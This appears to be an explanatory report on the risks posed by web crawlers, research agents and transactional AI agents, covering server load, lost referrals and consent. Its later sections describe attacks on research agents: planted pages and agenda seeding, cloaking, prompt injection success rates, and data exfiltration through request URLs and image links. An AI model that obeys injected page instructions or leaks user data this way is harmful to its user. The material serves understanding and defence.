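# Risk profiles of web crawlers, research agents and transactional AI agents

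## What separates a web crawler, a research agent and an agent that completes transactions?

Web crawlers, research agents and transactional agents are automated programs that visit websites. A crawler fetches pages in bulk, on its operator's schedule, to build a search index or a dataset for training AI models. A research agent is an AI system that searches and reads pages at a user's request to answer a question or write a report. A transactional agent is an AI system that changes something on a user's behalf, for example by ordering a product, booking a flight or submitting a form. The operator is the company that runs the crawler or supplies the agent, and the user is the person the agent reads or acts for. The site owner is the person or organisation that runs the website.

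Automated visitors, or bots, of every kind made up 51% of all web traffic in 2024, and AI bots made up 8.7% of traffic to ordinary web pages in 2025, according to industry counts cited in *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), a study of AI systems that browse the web. *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker), an announcement by the internet company Cloudflare, describes a bargain that held for 30 years, in which site owners let crawlers copy their sites and search engines sent them visitors in return. That bargain doesn't cover a program that signs in as a customer and places an order.

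### What a web request contains

A person using a browser and an automated bot both visit a website by sending requests to its server, the computer that hosts the site. The server sends back a response to each request, usually a page. Requests and responses follow HTTP, the web's transfer protocol. The current standard, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), defines what each part of a request means.

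A request begins with a method, a single word such as GET or POST that specifies the action requested, and the address of the page. Further lines describe the sender, including the user-agent string, in which a program identifies itself. The string for OpenAI's training crawler contains "GPTBot/1.4" and a link to a page about the bot, while the string for its search crawler contains the bot's own name and also the names Chrome and Safari. The protocol does not verify these descriptions. Fielding and colleagues discourage programs from using each other's names, but a bot that identifies itself as Chrome will still receive the page.

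An IP address, which identifies an internet connection, is harder to fake than the name in a request because the server sends its response to that address. Operators such as OpenAI therefore publish the IP addresses their bots use, so a site owner can check whether a request that gives a bot's name came from one of those addresses.

Cookies matter most for agents that act. HTTP treats each request in isolation, so a server needs some way to connect a customer's fifth request with the first four. A cookie is a small piece of data that the server sends to the browser and the browser returns with later requests. *Using HTTP cookies*, a page in Mozilla's technical documentation, explains how signing in works. The user submits a name and password, and if they are correct, the server replies with a cookie that contains a session ID. The browser attaches that cookie to every later request, and the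 server looks up the ID and returns the user's own version of the page. The user sends the password only once, and from then on the server treats anyone who presents the session ID as the customer, so Mozilla warns that a thief with a stolen ID could take control of a bank or shopping account. For the same reason, an AI agent working in a browser where the user has already signed in needs no password.

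HTTP also distinguishes requests that only read data from those that may change it. A GET request asks for a copy of a page, while a POST request gives the server data to process, such as the fields of an order form. The standard calls a method "safe" if its meaning is essentially read-only. Fielding and colleagues explain that this distinction lets crawlers work "without fear of causing harm" and lets a browser warn the user before an unsafe action. Mozilla's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* gives the example of a shop, where a safe request should never trigger an order. A program can repeat a GET any number of times, but two identical POSTs may produce two orders. If the connection drops before the server confirms, the standard therefore advises against automatically resending a POST unless the program can tell that the first one never took effect or that a repeat would do no harm.

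This convention works only to the extent that site owners follow it. Some content-editing software puts actions into ordinary links, with addresses that end in something like "page?do=delete". A crawler that follows every link on such a site will delete pages while trying to read them. Under the standard, the site owner is at fault, because a sender is accountable only for what it requested. Crawlers usually only read, but they do not keep strictly to GET. According to http.dev's *HTTP Methods*, Google's crawlers also send POST requests and a small number of rarer types. Scripts on a page trigger the rarer types when the crawler renders it.

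### Three visits to one product page

Suppose a small online shop sells a coffee grinder for $89.

The first visitor is a crawler such as GPTBot or Anthropic's ClaudeBot. It works through a long list of addresses, which includes the coffee grinder's page because another page linked to it. No user has asked it about grinders. A crawler that follows convention first reads robots.txt, a text file in which the site owner states which crawlers may fetch which paths. It then sends a GET request for the page, stores a copy, extracts the links and moves on to the next product. It may well go through the whole catalogue this way and return later to check for changes. It has no account with the shop. The copy ends up in a search index or a training dataset.

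The second visit starts when a person asks a chatbot which shop sells this grinder most cheaply. The research agent runs a search, picks a few promising shops and requests their pages while the user waits. Operators often give this job to a separate bot called a user-triggered fetcher, which requests pages in response to a user's question. OpenAI's is ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI says does no automatic crawling, and Anthropic's is Claude-User. The fetcher sends a GET request much like the crawler's and passes the page's text to the model. The model compares the price with the others and writes an answer, so the user may never see the shop's own page. The shop's server does the same work per page as it did for the crawler, but for one page instead of a thousand.

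In the third visit, the user tells an agent to order the grinder if it costs less than $90. The agent opens the page, signs in if the browser isn't already signed in, puts the grinder in the cart, fills in the delivery address and presses the order button. Several of these steps send data for the server to act on, and the last creates an order and charges a card.

Many agents of this kind are browser agents, AI systems that operate a web browser by reading the screen or page and clicking and typing. Wang and colleagues describe the usual design, in which a language model plans, a set of tools lets it click, type and scroll, and a standing instruction governs how it works. At each step, the software gives the model the current page as a screenshot, its underlying structure, or both. The model outputs the next tool call, the software carries it out, and the loop repeats with the changed page.

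The researchers tested seven browser agents on a mock website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a discussion forum, running each agent about 1,000 times across the three tasks. All seven reliably completed every task, typically within three minutes, though the slowest, an open-source agent called Skyvern, needed up to ten minutes for the flight form. The shopping task covered search, filters, choosing an item and using the cart, so the result is good evidence that agents can use an online shop. It is weaker evidence about real purchases, which involve real money and pages that may be confusing or hostile.

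### The properties that determine risk

The table compares the three visits. Its entries describe the typical case.

| | Crawler | Research agent | Transactional agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the visit | The operator, on its own schedule | A user, with a question | A user, with a task |
| Pages fetched | Up to the whole site, repeatedly | A few for each question | The few between product and receipt |
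| Credentials | None | Usually none | The user's account, address and payment card |
| Change on the server | None intended | None intended | An order, booking, payment or message |
| Can anyone undo it? | A search entry, yes; training, hardly | A wrong answer, until the user relies on it | Only on the seller's terms |
| Who is harmed first | The site owner | The user, if the answer is wrong; the site owner, who loses a visitor | The user, and then the seller |

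A transactional agent sends fewer requests than a crawler but has more authority. Serving one more page adds almost no load to a shop's server, so the burden from a crawler depends on the total number of requests, and the site owner can see it building up. A transactional agent may send only a dozen requests, but a single one can result in the wrong purchase.

Credentials make the largest difference, because they determine how much a mistake can affect. A crawler that malfunctions in the shop can reach only what the shop shows to the public. A browser agent may reach much more. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) lists passwords, email accounts, calendars and financial accounts among the things such agents can access through the browser. An error during the grinder purchase could therefore damage an account unrelated to the purchase.

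Reversibility is less clear-cut than the table suggests. Crawling changes nothing on the shop's server, but some of its effects are nearly permanent. OpenAI says its search results take about 24 hours to reflect a change in a site's robots.txt. There is no equivalent for training. Lee and Becker describe the data as "permanently absorbed" into the model, and when a site blocks ClaudeBot, Anthropic takes this as a signal to exclude the site's *future* material from its training data. A mistaken order is often easy to reverse if the seller takes returns, but a non-refundable flight or a message already sent is harder to undo.

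### Cloudflare's classification

Cloudflare filters traffic to more than a fifth of web domains, so how it classifies bots matters in practice. In July 2026 it introduced three categories that every customer can allow or block separately. Cloudflare (2026) defines Search as crawlers that index content to answer questions about it later, and Training as crawlers that take content to train or fine-tune a model. Agent covers real-time automated activity on a person's behalf, including both chat fetchers such as ChatGPT-User and AI systems that control a browser.

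Cloudflare's *Verified bots* gives a longer list of eleven behaviours, including price scraping, security testing, link previews and a separate Transact category for checkout and other transactions on behalf of users. Of the three presets, Search and Training both cover crawling, while Agent covers research agents and much of what transactional agents do, since an agent has to look at a product before buying it. Transact is not one of the presets, so a shop has no simple switch that lets programs read its prices but keeps them out of the checkout. The Agent setting applies to both price checks and purchases, including in the default for new domains from 15 September 2026, which blocks Agent and Training bots on pages with advertisements.

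Many bots fall into several categories. Lee and Becker name Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot as crawlers that serve both search and training. *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up* reproduces Cloudflare's breakdown of why bots crawl the web, in which training accounts for 51.8%, mixed purposes for 36.6% and search alone for 8.6%. Lee and Becker urge operators to run a separate crawler for each purpose, so that site owners can tell why a bot is visiting. OpenAI has separate bots for search and training, but where a site allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for the two purposes.

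Cloudflare assigns these labels according to what a bot *may* do on a site. They give a shop little information about what the bot is doing on a particular visit, which the shop would want to know if an agent can both read and buy. A second label helps a little. Cloudflare marks a bot as Direct if only its operator can send requests through it, and as Intermediary if many different end users can. Crawlers are normally Direct and agents are normally Intermediary. A site owner may have good reason to trust the company that runs an Intermediary but no reason to trust the stranger giving it instructions.

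### Borderline cases

The three classes describe what a program does on a visit, and a single product can move from one to another within a minute. The clearest example is Google-Agent, which Google describes as serving agents that "navigate the web and perform actions upon user request". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Adds Google-Agent User Agent* (2026) reported that Google added it to its list of user-triggered fetchers in March 2026. Its requests carry the same name whether the agent is comparing grinders or buying one. Anthropic uses separate names, Claude-User for fetching pages and Claude-Agent for the browsers it hosts to complete tasks. OpenAI makes the distinction less clear, because its description of ChatGPT-User covers page visits to answer a question but also mentions a feature that lets users interact with outside applications.

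Some research agents read with the user's credentials. An agent that searches someone's order history to find out what they paid for their last grinder is a research agent by purpose, because it changes nothing in the shop. But its signed-in session also lets it place an order. It therefore belongs with the transactional agents on the credentials row of the table, and an attacker would be after those credentials. Operators have begun to address this. eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Its Own Browser for Web Tasks* reports that Claude's built-in browser gives users finer control over which parts of their online identity an agent can use.

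Browser agents also differ in where the browser runs. A hosted agent runs on the operator's servers, so its requests come from the operator's IP addresses and may carry a name such as Google-Agent. A local agent runs on the user's computer, either as an extension, like Claude for Chrome, or as a complete browser, like OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. Its requests come from the user's home connection with the user-agent string of an ordinary browser. If the user has signed in to the shop, the requests also carry the user's cookies, so the shop's server records the grinder order as coming from a returning customer. Wang and colleagues conclude that IP address and user-agent string cannot distinguish a local agent from a person.

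Agents still differ from people in how they handle a page. Wang and colleagues compared their seven agents with 56 students doing the same tasks, and found that some agents pasted text where a person would type it, or jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the screen. They add that future agents may behave more like people.

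## What harm do web crawlers do?

A crawler needs no password and leaves a site's data unchanged. Its harms come from the number of pages it requests and from what its operator does with the copies. Site owners pay to serve those requests, and they may lose readers to search pages and chatbots that answer questions using their material. The operator may also train a model on that material without permission. Serving costs have the best evidence because servers log every request.

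### Server load

Large websites reduce the work of serving popular pages by caching them, keeping a ready copy close to the reader. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, runs data centres around the world for this purpose. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) explain in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that when someone opens an article, the nearest data centre stores a copy for the next reader in the region. If nobody there has opened the article for a while, the request goes to a core data centre, which looks up the page and sends it back.

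People tend to read about the same topics at the same time, so copies of pages stored nearby serve most of them. Crawlers also request pages that nobody has opened for months, so many of their requests go to the core data centre. Mueller and colleagues found that bots accounted for about 35% of Wikimedia's pageviews but at least 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic. If the two percentages count comparable requests, a bot's pageview was about three and a half times as likely as a person's to need the core data centre.

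Crawlers also use up spare capacity. The bandwidth Wikimedia needed for images and video grew by 50% from January 2024, mostly because of programs that collect pictures from Wikimedia Commons, its library of 144 million media files. When the former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people played a 90-minute video of a 1980 debate. Network traffic doubled and some of Wikimedia's connections filled up for about an hour, which slowed pages for some readers. Human viewers caused that surge, but Mueller and colleagues say the growth in bot traffic had left less spare capacity for it.

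HaeB, a Wikipedia editor who commented on the article, thought the foundation was partly at fault. The foundation has long offered Wikipedia's text as a bulk download, which avoids millions of page requests, but for more than a decade it had offered no bulk download of the files on Commons. Mueller replied that bots were also scraping material that was available in bulk, probably because their operators prefer one tool that works on every site.

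Crawlers also burden git.kernel.org, the site that holds the Linux kernel's source code and a record of every change to it. Anyone can copy the whole history with one command, but *Creepy crawlies* (Ryabitsev, 2026) describes crawlers that request a separate web page for each change. The history contains about 1.48 million changes and the site hosts 922 nearly identical copies of it, which makes about 1.4 billion pages, almost all of them duplicates. The server has to generate each page on request. In August 2026 Ryabitsev reported that 14 to 16 of the site's 90 processor cores, about a sixth of its capacity, did nothing but generate these pages, and estimated that only 2% of requests were legitimate. The site still usually responds quickly, and Ryabitsev blames most of its outages on developers' badly designed build systems, so the crawlers' main effect here is a permanent load on its servers.

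Smaller sites have less capacity to absorb crawler traffic. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, one open-source project received 81,000 requests in about two and a half hours in 2025, or nine a second, and only 3% of them passed a test meant to keep bots out. PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026) reports that the server for a database of American philanthropists delivered 1.28 million pages in one week of August 2026, while the site's visitor statistics recorded 5,977 pageviews, or one for every 214 pages served. Those statistics miss people whose browsers block scripts, but that could explain only a small part of the difference.

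Libraries and museums have reported outages. For *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?*, Weinberg (2025) surveyed institutions with online collections. Of the 43 that replied, 39 had seen traffic rise, and 27 of those attributed the rise at least partly to bots collecting AI training data. Many had noticed nothing until their site went down. At the University of North Carolina's libraries, searches containing the words "Finnish" and "music" rose from about 15 in all of November 2024 to 11,329 on 4 December alone. Some respondents saw bots but no meaningful effect, and Weinberg warns that institutions with bot trouble were more likely to answer. In a 2025 survey by the Confederation of Open Access Repositories, whose members host free copies of research papers, more than 90% of the 66 respondents had problems with aggressive bots, often several times a week, according to the Open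 Scholarship Policy Observatory. That survey probably also overrepresents institutions with bot trouble.

The load from crawlers remained high in 2026. In March, Tweed's *New global API rate limits* (2026) reported that automated requests were still placing an "unsustainable load" on Wikimedia, and announced limits on its interfaces for programs, where about a third of requests came from unidentified senders. heise online's *OpenStreetMap is concerned* reported that mass scraping was raising costs at OpenStreetMap, a free, volunteer-maintained map. By mid-2026, LWN's *An update on the scraper situation* reported that the problem was still growing. Bots made 57.4% of requests for web pages across Cloudflare's network in early June 2026, according to PPC Land's *crawl to referral ratio*, an overview in the marketing trade press. Much of this crawling is of no use even to the operators. PPC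 Land cites Cloudflare's argument that more than half of the crawling by bots Cloudflare considers legitimate fetches pages that have not changed since the last visit.

### Lost visits

Site owners used to tolerate crawling because search engines sent them readers. The crawl-to-referral ratio, the number of pages an operator's bots request for each visitor the operator sends back, measures how far that exchange still holds. *The crawl before the fall… of referrals* (Belson and Rhea) explains how Cloudflare calculates it. Cloudflare counts web page requests from all of an operator's bots together, including training crawlers, search crawlers and user-triggered fetchers. It divides that total by the number of page requests whose Referer header, where the browser names the site on which the user clicked a link, contains one of the operator's addresses.

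Suppose one AI company's bots request 6,000 pages from the coffee grinder shop in a month, and four people follow links to the shop from the company's chatbot. The ratio is 1,500 to 1. Four more people come from the chatbot's phone app, but the shop's server cannot connect them with the company because apps often leave out the Referer header. Counting them would lower the ratio to 750 to 1. Belson and Rhea acknowledge that their figures may be too high for this reason, by an unknown amount.

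The most often quoted ratios of pages crawled to visitors sent for June 2025 are about 14 to 1 for Google, 1,700 to 1 for OpenAI and 73,000 to 1 for Anthropic. For 19 to 26 June, Belson and Rhea put Anthropic at 70,900 to 1. The French company Mistral was at the other end, at 0.1 to 1, which means it sent ten visitors for every page it crawled. Google's ratio varies between Cloudflare's own figures. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare gave about 15 to 1 for May 2025 and about 14 to 1 in August, but 5.4 to 1 in its monthly data for July, and never reconciled them.

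The table gives pages crawled per visitor in 2025. The January and July columns come from PPC Land's summary of Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap*, and the August column comes from a separate Cloudflare post.

| Operator | January | July | First week of August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 286,930 | 38,065 | nearly 50,000 |
| OpenAI | 1,217 | 1,091 | 887 |
| Perplexity | 54.6 | 194.8 | 118 |
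| Google | 3.8 | 5.4 | – |

Anthropic's ratio fell by 87% in six months, which Cloudflare linked to Claude gaining web search with clickable sources. It has apparently fallen much further since. PatronView cites a Cloudflare average of about 3,000 to 1, but measured 35,000 to 1 on its own site in June 2026. The ratio on a single site can therefore be very different from the network average, and the 2025 figures that people still quote are no longer reliable.

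The ratio also does not measure how many readers a site has lost to AI. Training crawlers do not produce links, so every page they fetch raises the ratio, even if no one has stopped visiting the site. Estimating lost readers requires tracking human traffic over time, as Wikimedia does. Its human pageviews fell by roughly 8% over several months of 2025 compared with the same months of 2024, according to a 404 Media report that FlowingData (2025) reproduces. The foundation attributes the decline to social media and generative AI, and especially to search engines that answer questions directly, often from Wikipedia. It has not measured how much each contributed, and it arrived at the 8% figure only after improving its methods for recognising bots. The decline matters to Wikipedia because its volunteers and donors come from its readership.

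Crawling for search and fetching for a chatbot both reduce visits to a site, because a user who reads an answer has less reason to open the page. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* reports that Google's referrals fell as it expanded AI Overviews, the summaries it places above its search results. The harm depends on what the site sells. If a research agent tells someone the price of a grinder, the shop may still sell the grinder. A newspaper funded by advertising earns money when a person opens an article, so it loses a reader when an agent reads the article for a user, even though the request puts almost no load on its server.

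Blocking AI crawlers does not seem to bring readers back. Research from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School, as described by PPC Land, found that publishers who blocked them lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The researchers used data on people's browsing, so the drop was not just missing bot traffic. An earlier version of the study put the loss at 23% of monthly visits for large publishers, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers attribute most of the loss to publishers' names appearing less often in AI answers.

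### Use without consent

A company may be allowed to read a page but not to use it for other purposes, such as training AI. Most text and pictures on the web are under copyright, and rights holders and AI companies are disputing in court whether training on them requires a licence. Weinberg found no sign that bots treated openly licensed collections differently from restricted ones. European copyright law provides for an enforceable opt-out, but Weinberg wrote in June 2025 that this had not yet led to a usable mechanism.

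Even an open licence may not cover everyone with an interest in the material. In 2019 IBM released a dataset of one million faces, taken from openly licensed photographs on Flickr, for research on facial recognition. Weinberg recounts that many of the uploaders were surprised, since few had foreseen this use when they chose the licence. The people in the pictures were in a weaker position still, because a photographer can license the copyright in a portrait without the person portrayed having agreed to appear in a dataset.

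Personal data can also pass through several crawlers in turn. PatronView's owner built profile pages for 1.5 million donors by scraping tax filings, annual reports and museums' published donor lists. Each fact was already public, but a profile that combines them reveals more than any single source. AI companies' crawlers then copied the profiles in bulk. Amazon's was reading 117,000 pages a day before PatronView blocked it. A donor who persuaded PatronView to delete their profile would still have to find every company that had copied it.

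A page is even harder to remove once an operator has used it to train a model. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts text better. Each page changes many parameters very slightly, and millions of other pages change the same ones. The operator can delete its stored copy of the page, but no separate part of the model holds what the model learned from it. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the page, which is far too expensive to do for each request. Researchers are developing cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, but it is difficult to verify that they remove everything the model learned from the page.

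The harm from how crawled content is later used is much harder to measure than server load. A site owner can count a crawler's requests but cannot see what happens to the copies, and a person whose data ends up in a training set may never find out.

Some organisations object only to how crawlers collect their material. Wikimedia and the kernel project give their content away and want people to copy it. Mueller and colleagues summarise their position as "Our content is free, our infrastructure is not". A newspaper may instead object that it never agreed to the use of its articles for training, even though it could easily afford to serve the pages.

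### The case for crawling

Search engines and much else that people rely on could not exist without crawlers. Noble (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes this case in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, an essay republished by Techdirt. Noble cites archives of old web pages, price comparison tools, and the work of journalists and researchers who look for security flaws or evidence of discrimination. Noble also grants that AI bots can slow sites down or knock them offline.

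*Breaking the Open Web Won't Stop the Bad Bots* (Bailey and Vartanian, 2026) describes how the *Wall Street Journal* used a crawler in 2022 to help collect more than 31,000 financial disclosures from about 12,000 senior US government employees. Its reporters found that nearly a quarter of federal officials had traded stock in industries that their agencies regulated. No newsroom could practically have gathered so many documents by hand.

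Bulk copying also protects the public against the owners of a site. HaeB points out that Wikimedia's principles support anyone's right to copy its projects and continue them elsewhere, whatever their motive. That right is of little use unless people can download the files. Spanish-speaking editors exercised the right in 2002, partly because they feared advertising, and HaeB thinks the possibility of another split is a major reason why Wikipedia still has no adverts.

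Measures against AI crawlers have begun to restrict these uses. More than 340 local news sites in the United States now limit the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that preserves copies of web pages, according to a May 2026 analysis by Nieman Lab that Techdirt quotes. Major publishers had started blocking it earlier because they feared AI companies would take their articles from its collection. If one of those local papers closes, its reporting may be lost. Ryabitsev is switching off features of git.kernel.org that create too many pages or take too many resources to run, and expects visitors without an account to lose some functions.

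### Why single visits do little damage

Weinberg notes that one bot visiting a site once a month has no meaningful effect on it. If bots push a server from its usual 20% of capacity to 40% for a few hours, visitors may notice no difference and the bill barely changes. If they push it to 100%, the site stops responding for everyone. The requests that bring it down are like the earlier ones, except that they arrive when no capacity is left. Some of the swarms that Weinberg's respondents described came from hundreds of thousands of internet addresses, and many of the bots in them behaved well individually.

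Lost visits add up in a similar way. Losing one reader makes little difference to a publisher, but losing 8% of them every month does real harm. A typical page is one of billions used in training and has almost no influence on the model by itself. Personal data is the main exception, because a single copy of a page containing someone's home address can be enough to hurt them if it reaches a person who means them harm.

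The damage builds up from many small requests, so it is often hard to tell who caused it. One institution in Weinberg's survey had trouble when AI scrapers and search engine crawlers arrived at the same time, and its staff could not determine which were responsible.

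## What can go wrong when an agent reads the web to answer a question?

A research agent fetches far fewer pages than a crawler, so it rarely strains a server, but site owners still lose visits. The person who asked the question bears most of the risk. They may get a wrong answer, or the agent may leak their private information while searching.

Suppose a user asks which coffee grinder under $100 lasts longest. The agent plans by splitting the question into smaller ones, such as which grinders cost less than $100 and what owners report after a year. It turns these into search queries, picks some of the results and fetches the pages. The content of those pages influences its next queries and the links it follows. Once it has enough material, it writes an answer with citations. A chatbot may go through this loop once or twice. "Deep research" products can visit hundreds of pages in a few minutes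 to tens of minutes, according to *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on such systems.

### Planning and searching

The agent first has to decide whether to search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four companies' models on the same 1,000 questions. GPT-5.3 searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. A model that doesn't search relies on its training data, which may be out of date, but searching does not guarantee a better answer. On the questions GPT-5.3 chose to search for, web access raised its factuality score from 2.81 to 3.50 out of 5. Claude scored slightly lower with search (3.29) than without it (3.41).

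The same researchers studied 171,264 real conversations donated by users. The typical number of search queries per question ranged from two for Claude to four for Grok. Agents take words for these queries from earlier in the conversation and from pages they have just read. A query can therefore reveal something the user mentioned ten minutes ago, and a page's author can influence what the agent searches for next.

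Luo and colleagues tested an attack called agenda seeding, which targets the planning step. The attacker publishes pages that introduce a made-up measure of quality. In the grinder example, this might be a "burr stability score" on which one brand does very well. The agent adopts the score as a criterion, searches for it and finds only the attacker's figures. In 3,520 research runs on an offline copy of the web, the attack made the attacker's product the top pick in 16% to 28% of reports.

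The planted pages contained no instructions, so filters that look for injected commands missed them. Tying the agent's searches to the original question did not help, probably because a new criterion looks like a reasonable part of a comparison. Telling the agent to verify what it read made the attack succeed less often but also made the reports less useful. The researchers' own defence, which labels material by its origin, kept the reports useful, but an attacker could get around it by spreading the planted content over several sites.

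### Planted pages

Research agents often read pages that anyone can comment on or edit, such as Reddit threads and most Wikipedia articles. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, put 176 questions to three open-source research systems. For many topics, the same few user-edited pages kept appearing, however the question was worded. The researchers then simulated adding a sentence to one of those pages by altering the search results before they reached the agent, which left the live web unchanged. In one run, they added a 12-word recommendation for a fictitious restaurant to a Reddit result, and the agent's report described the restaurant as "highly recommended".

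Adding as few as 13 words to one page got the attacker's product into 38% to 51% of reports when the altered text reached the agent. If it reached the agent half the time, about a fifth to a quarter of all reports would mention the product. In another test, with 460 questions about dietary supplements, changing a single page could get a made-up compound recommended 10% of the time. Zhang and colleagues could not try the attack on OpenAI's or Google's research products without planting false text on the live web, but they found that 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research pointed to user-edited pages.

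Excluding all user-edited pages stopped the attack but made the reports worse. Forums contain much of what owners say about a product after a year of use, which is the information needed to answer the grinder question. Automatic filters did not reliably catch the added sentence, which looks like any other recommendation.

Agents that do scientific research have a similar weakness. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), AI research systems retrieved a fabricated dataset in 84% of runs. In about half of all runs, the final write-up used findings from the fake data without a caveat. Some agents questioned the methods behind the genuine dataset while accepting the fake one.

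An agent that compares several sources can still be misled, because an attacker can publish several pages that agree with each other. Luo and colleagues describe a test of ten agents in which fake pages that confirmed one another made the agents worse at recognising suspicious evidence. The agents checked more when prompted to verify claims, but they rarely corrected a claim they had already accepted.

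Governments have tried to influence AI answers with far more pages. A Moscow-based network called Pravda published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, concluded that the network aimed to influence chatbots rather than human readers. In NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading AI tools repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

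A more recent test had better results. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. They also failed less often than traditional search engines, which NPR counted as failing when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. The test had only 30 questions, all in English, so it cannot show that the problem has gone away, but it suggests that flooding the web with articles is not enough to control most answers.

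Flooding seems to work better on topics that few reliable sources cover. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In a 2026 example from NewsGuard, Microsoft's Copilot answered a question about a petition to impeach Taiwan's president by citing AmigoNews.net, one of a network of 13 fake news sites.

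A site can also send an agent a different page from the one people see. Many fetchers use recognisable names, such as ChatGPT-User, so a server can choose its response by name. A user who opens the citation to check it will then find nothing wrong. Spammers have long used this trick, called cloaking, on search engines' crawlers. But none of the 34 studies of research agents that Luo and colleagues reviewed looked at it specifically.

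Some unreliable sources come from other AI systems. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of techniques for getting pages into AI answers, cites a study in which a detector labelled about 16% of 19,154 source pages as AI-generated. Such detectors are sometimes wrong, but an error in one AI system's answer can still end up in a page that another system uses as a source.

### Instructions hidden in a page

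While planted claims change an agent's conclusions about grinders, prompt injection can change its actions. Prompt injection is text placed in content that an AI system reads, which the system wrongly treats as instructions. Language models are vulnerable to it because they receive the operator's instructions, the user's question and the text of every page in one stream. The operator can mark where a page begins and ends, but the model respects these marks only because it learned to in training, and it sometimes fails. People may not notice the injected instructions, most of which were invisible to human readers in a large study of real web pages cited by Luo and colleagues.

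How often injection works depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models on 1,024 tasks, first with a fixed injection for each task, then with revisions based on the agent's behaviour, up to 64 attempts in total. The table shows the rounded percentage of tasks on which the attacker succeeded against four of the models. The last two columns split the 64-attempt results by the attacker's goal.

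| Model | Fixed text | Up to 64 attempts | To change the answer | To change something on the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 31 | 41 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 65 | 81 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 79 | 86 | 59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 93 | 97 | 84 |

A persistent attacker succeeded against GPT-5.5 on about two thirds of tasks, although it would look like the safest of the four models if judged by the fixed-text column alone. Attackers found it easier to change the answer than to get the agent to change something on the site for all four models, so resistance to injected purchases is poor evidence that an agent's answers are safe.

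*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out a harmful action and also met the contest's conditions for concealing it. These criteria are demanding, but participants had an advantage because they could see the full conversation. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who made 64 independent attempts would have about a 27% chance of succeeding at least once.

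Other tests show that newer models are not always safer. *INFUSE* (2026) tested agents without added defences, and attackers compromised 19.6% of runs on average. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5 and 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4, but 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. The success rate also depends on how the text reaches the agent. In *LivePI* (2026), injections in emails succeeded 2% to 20% of the time depending on the model, while injections in group chats worked on every model tested.

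Operators can train models to ignore instructions in outside text, or run a separate program that looks for injections. Luo and colleagues note that attackers who adapt to such defences have repeatedly broken them. A stricter design sets the agent's steps before the agent reads any outside text, so no page can add a new one. This works for a task like summarising three named pages, but it works poorly for research, where the agent has to decide what to look up next from what it has just read.

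### Leaks through requests

An agent that only reads can still send information out. Every request contains a URL, which can include almost any text, and the server that receives the request can record it. Even a GET request, which HTTP classes as "safe", can therefore leak a secret.

The danger is greatest when an agent has access to private data, reads text that strangers can write and can send requests to a stranger's server. Suppose the user has connected their email account so that the agent can check what they paid for their last grinder. A review page contains a hidden instruction telling the agent to copy details from the mailbox into the address of the next page it requests. If the agent follows the instruction, the owner of the requested page can read those details in the server's log, even though the agent has placed no order and altered no file. Luo and colleagues cite a demonstration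 in which a malicious website caused an agent with search tools to retrieve confidential company data and send it to the attacker. They also describe a version in which the agent's answer contains an image link with private data in it. The user's app loads the image automatically, which sends the data.

Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this attack. The simplest way is to do web research in a session that has no access to email or files. An operator can also restrict the agent to addresses that the user supplied or a search engine returned, and stop answers from loading images from unknown sites. The drawback of restricting addresses is that the agent can no longer follow links on a page, which is often how a researcher gets from a news report to the original document.

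An agent's search queries can reveal private information even if none of the pages it reads are malicious. Luo and colleagues describe MosaicLeaks, a test with 1,001 research tasks that combined private company documents with the public web. A model that saw only the agent's queries could infer what the company was researching and some of the contents of its documents. Agents that were better at the tasks tended to leak more, because they put more context into their queries. Vaguer queries would reduce the leaks, but the agent would also find less. Hiding the queries would not fully prevent leaks either. In another study, the order in which an agent visited websites, together with technical data about its traffic, was enough to infer its instructions and characteristics of its user.

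### Citations that do not support the answer

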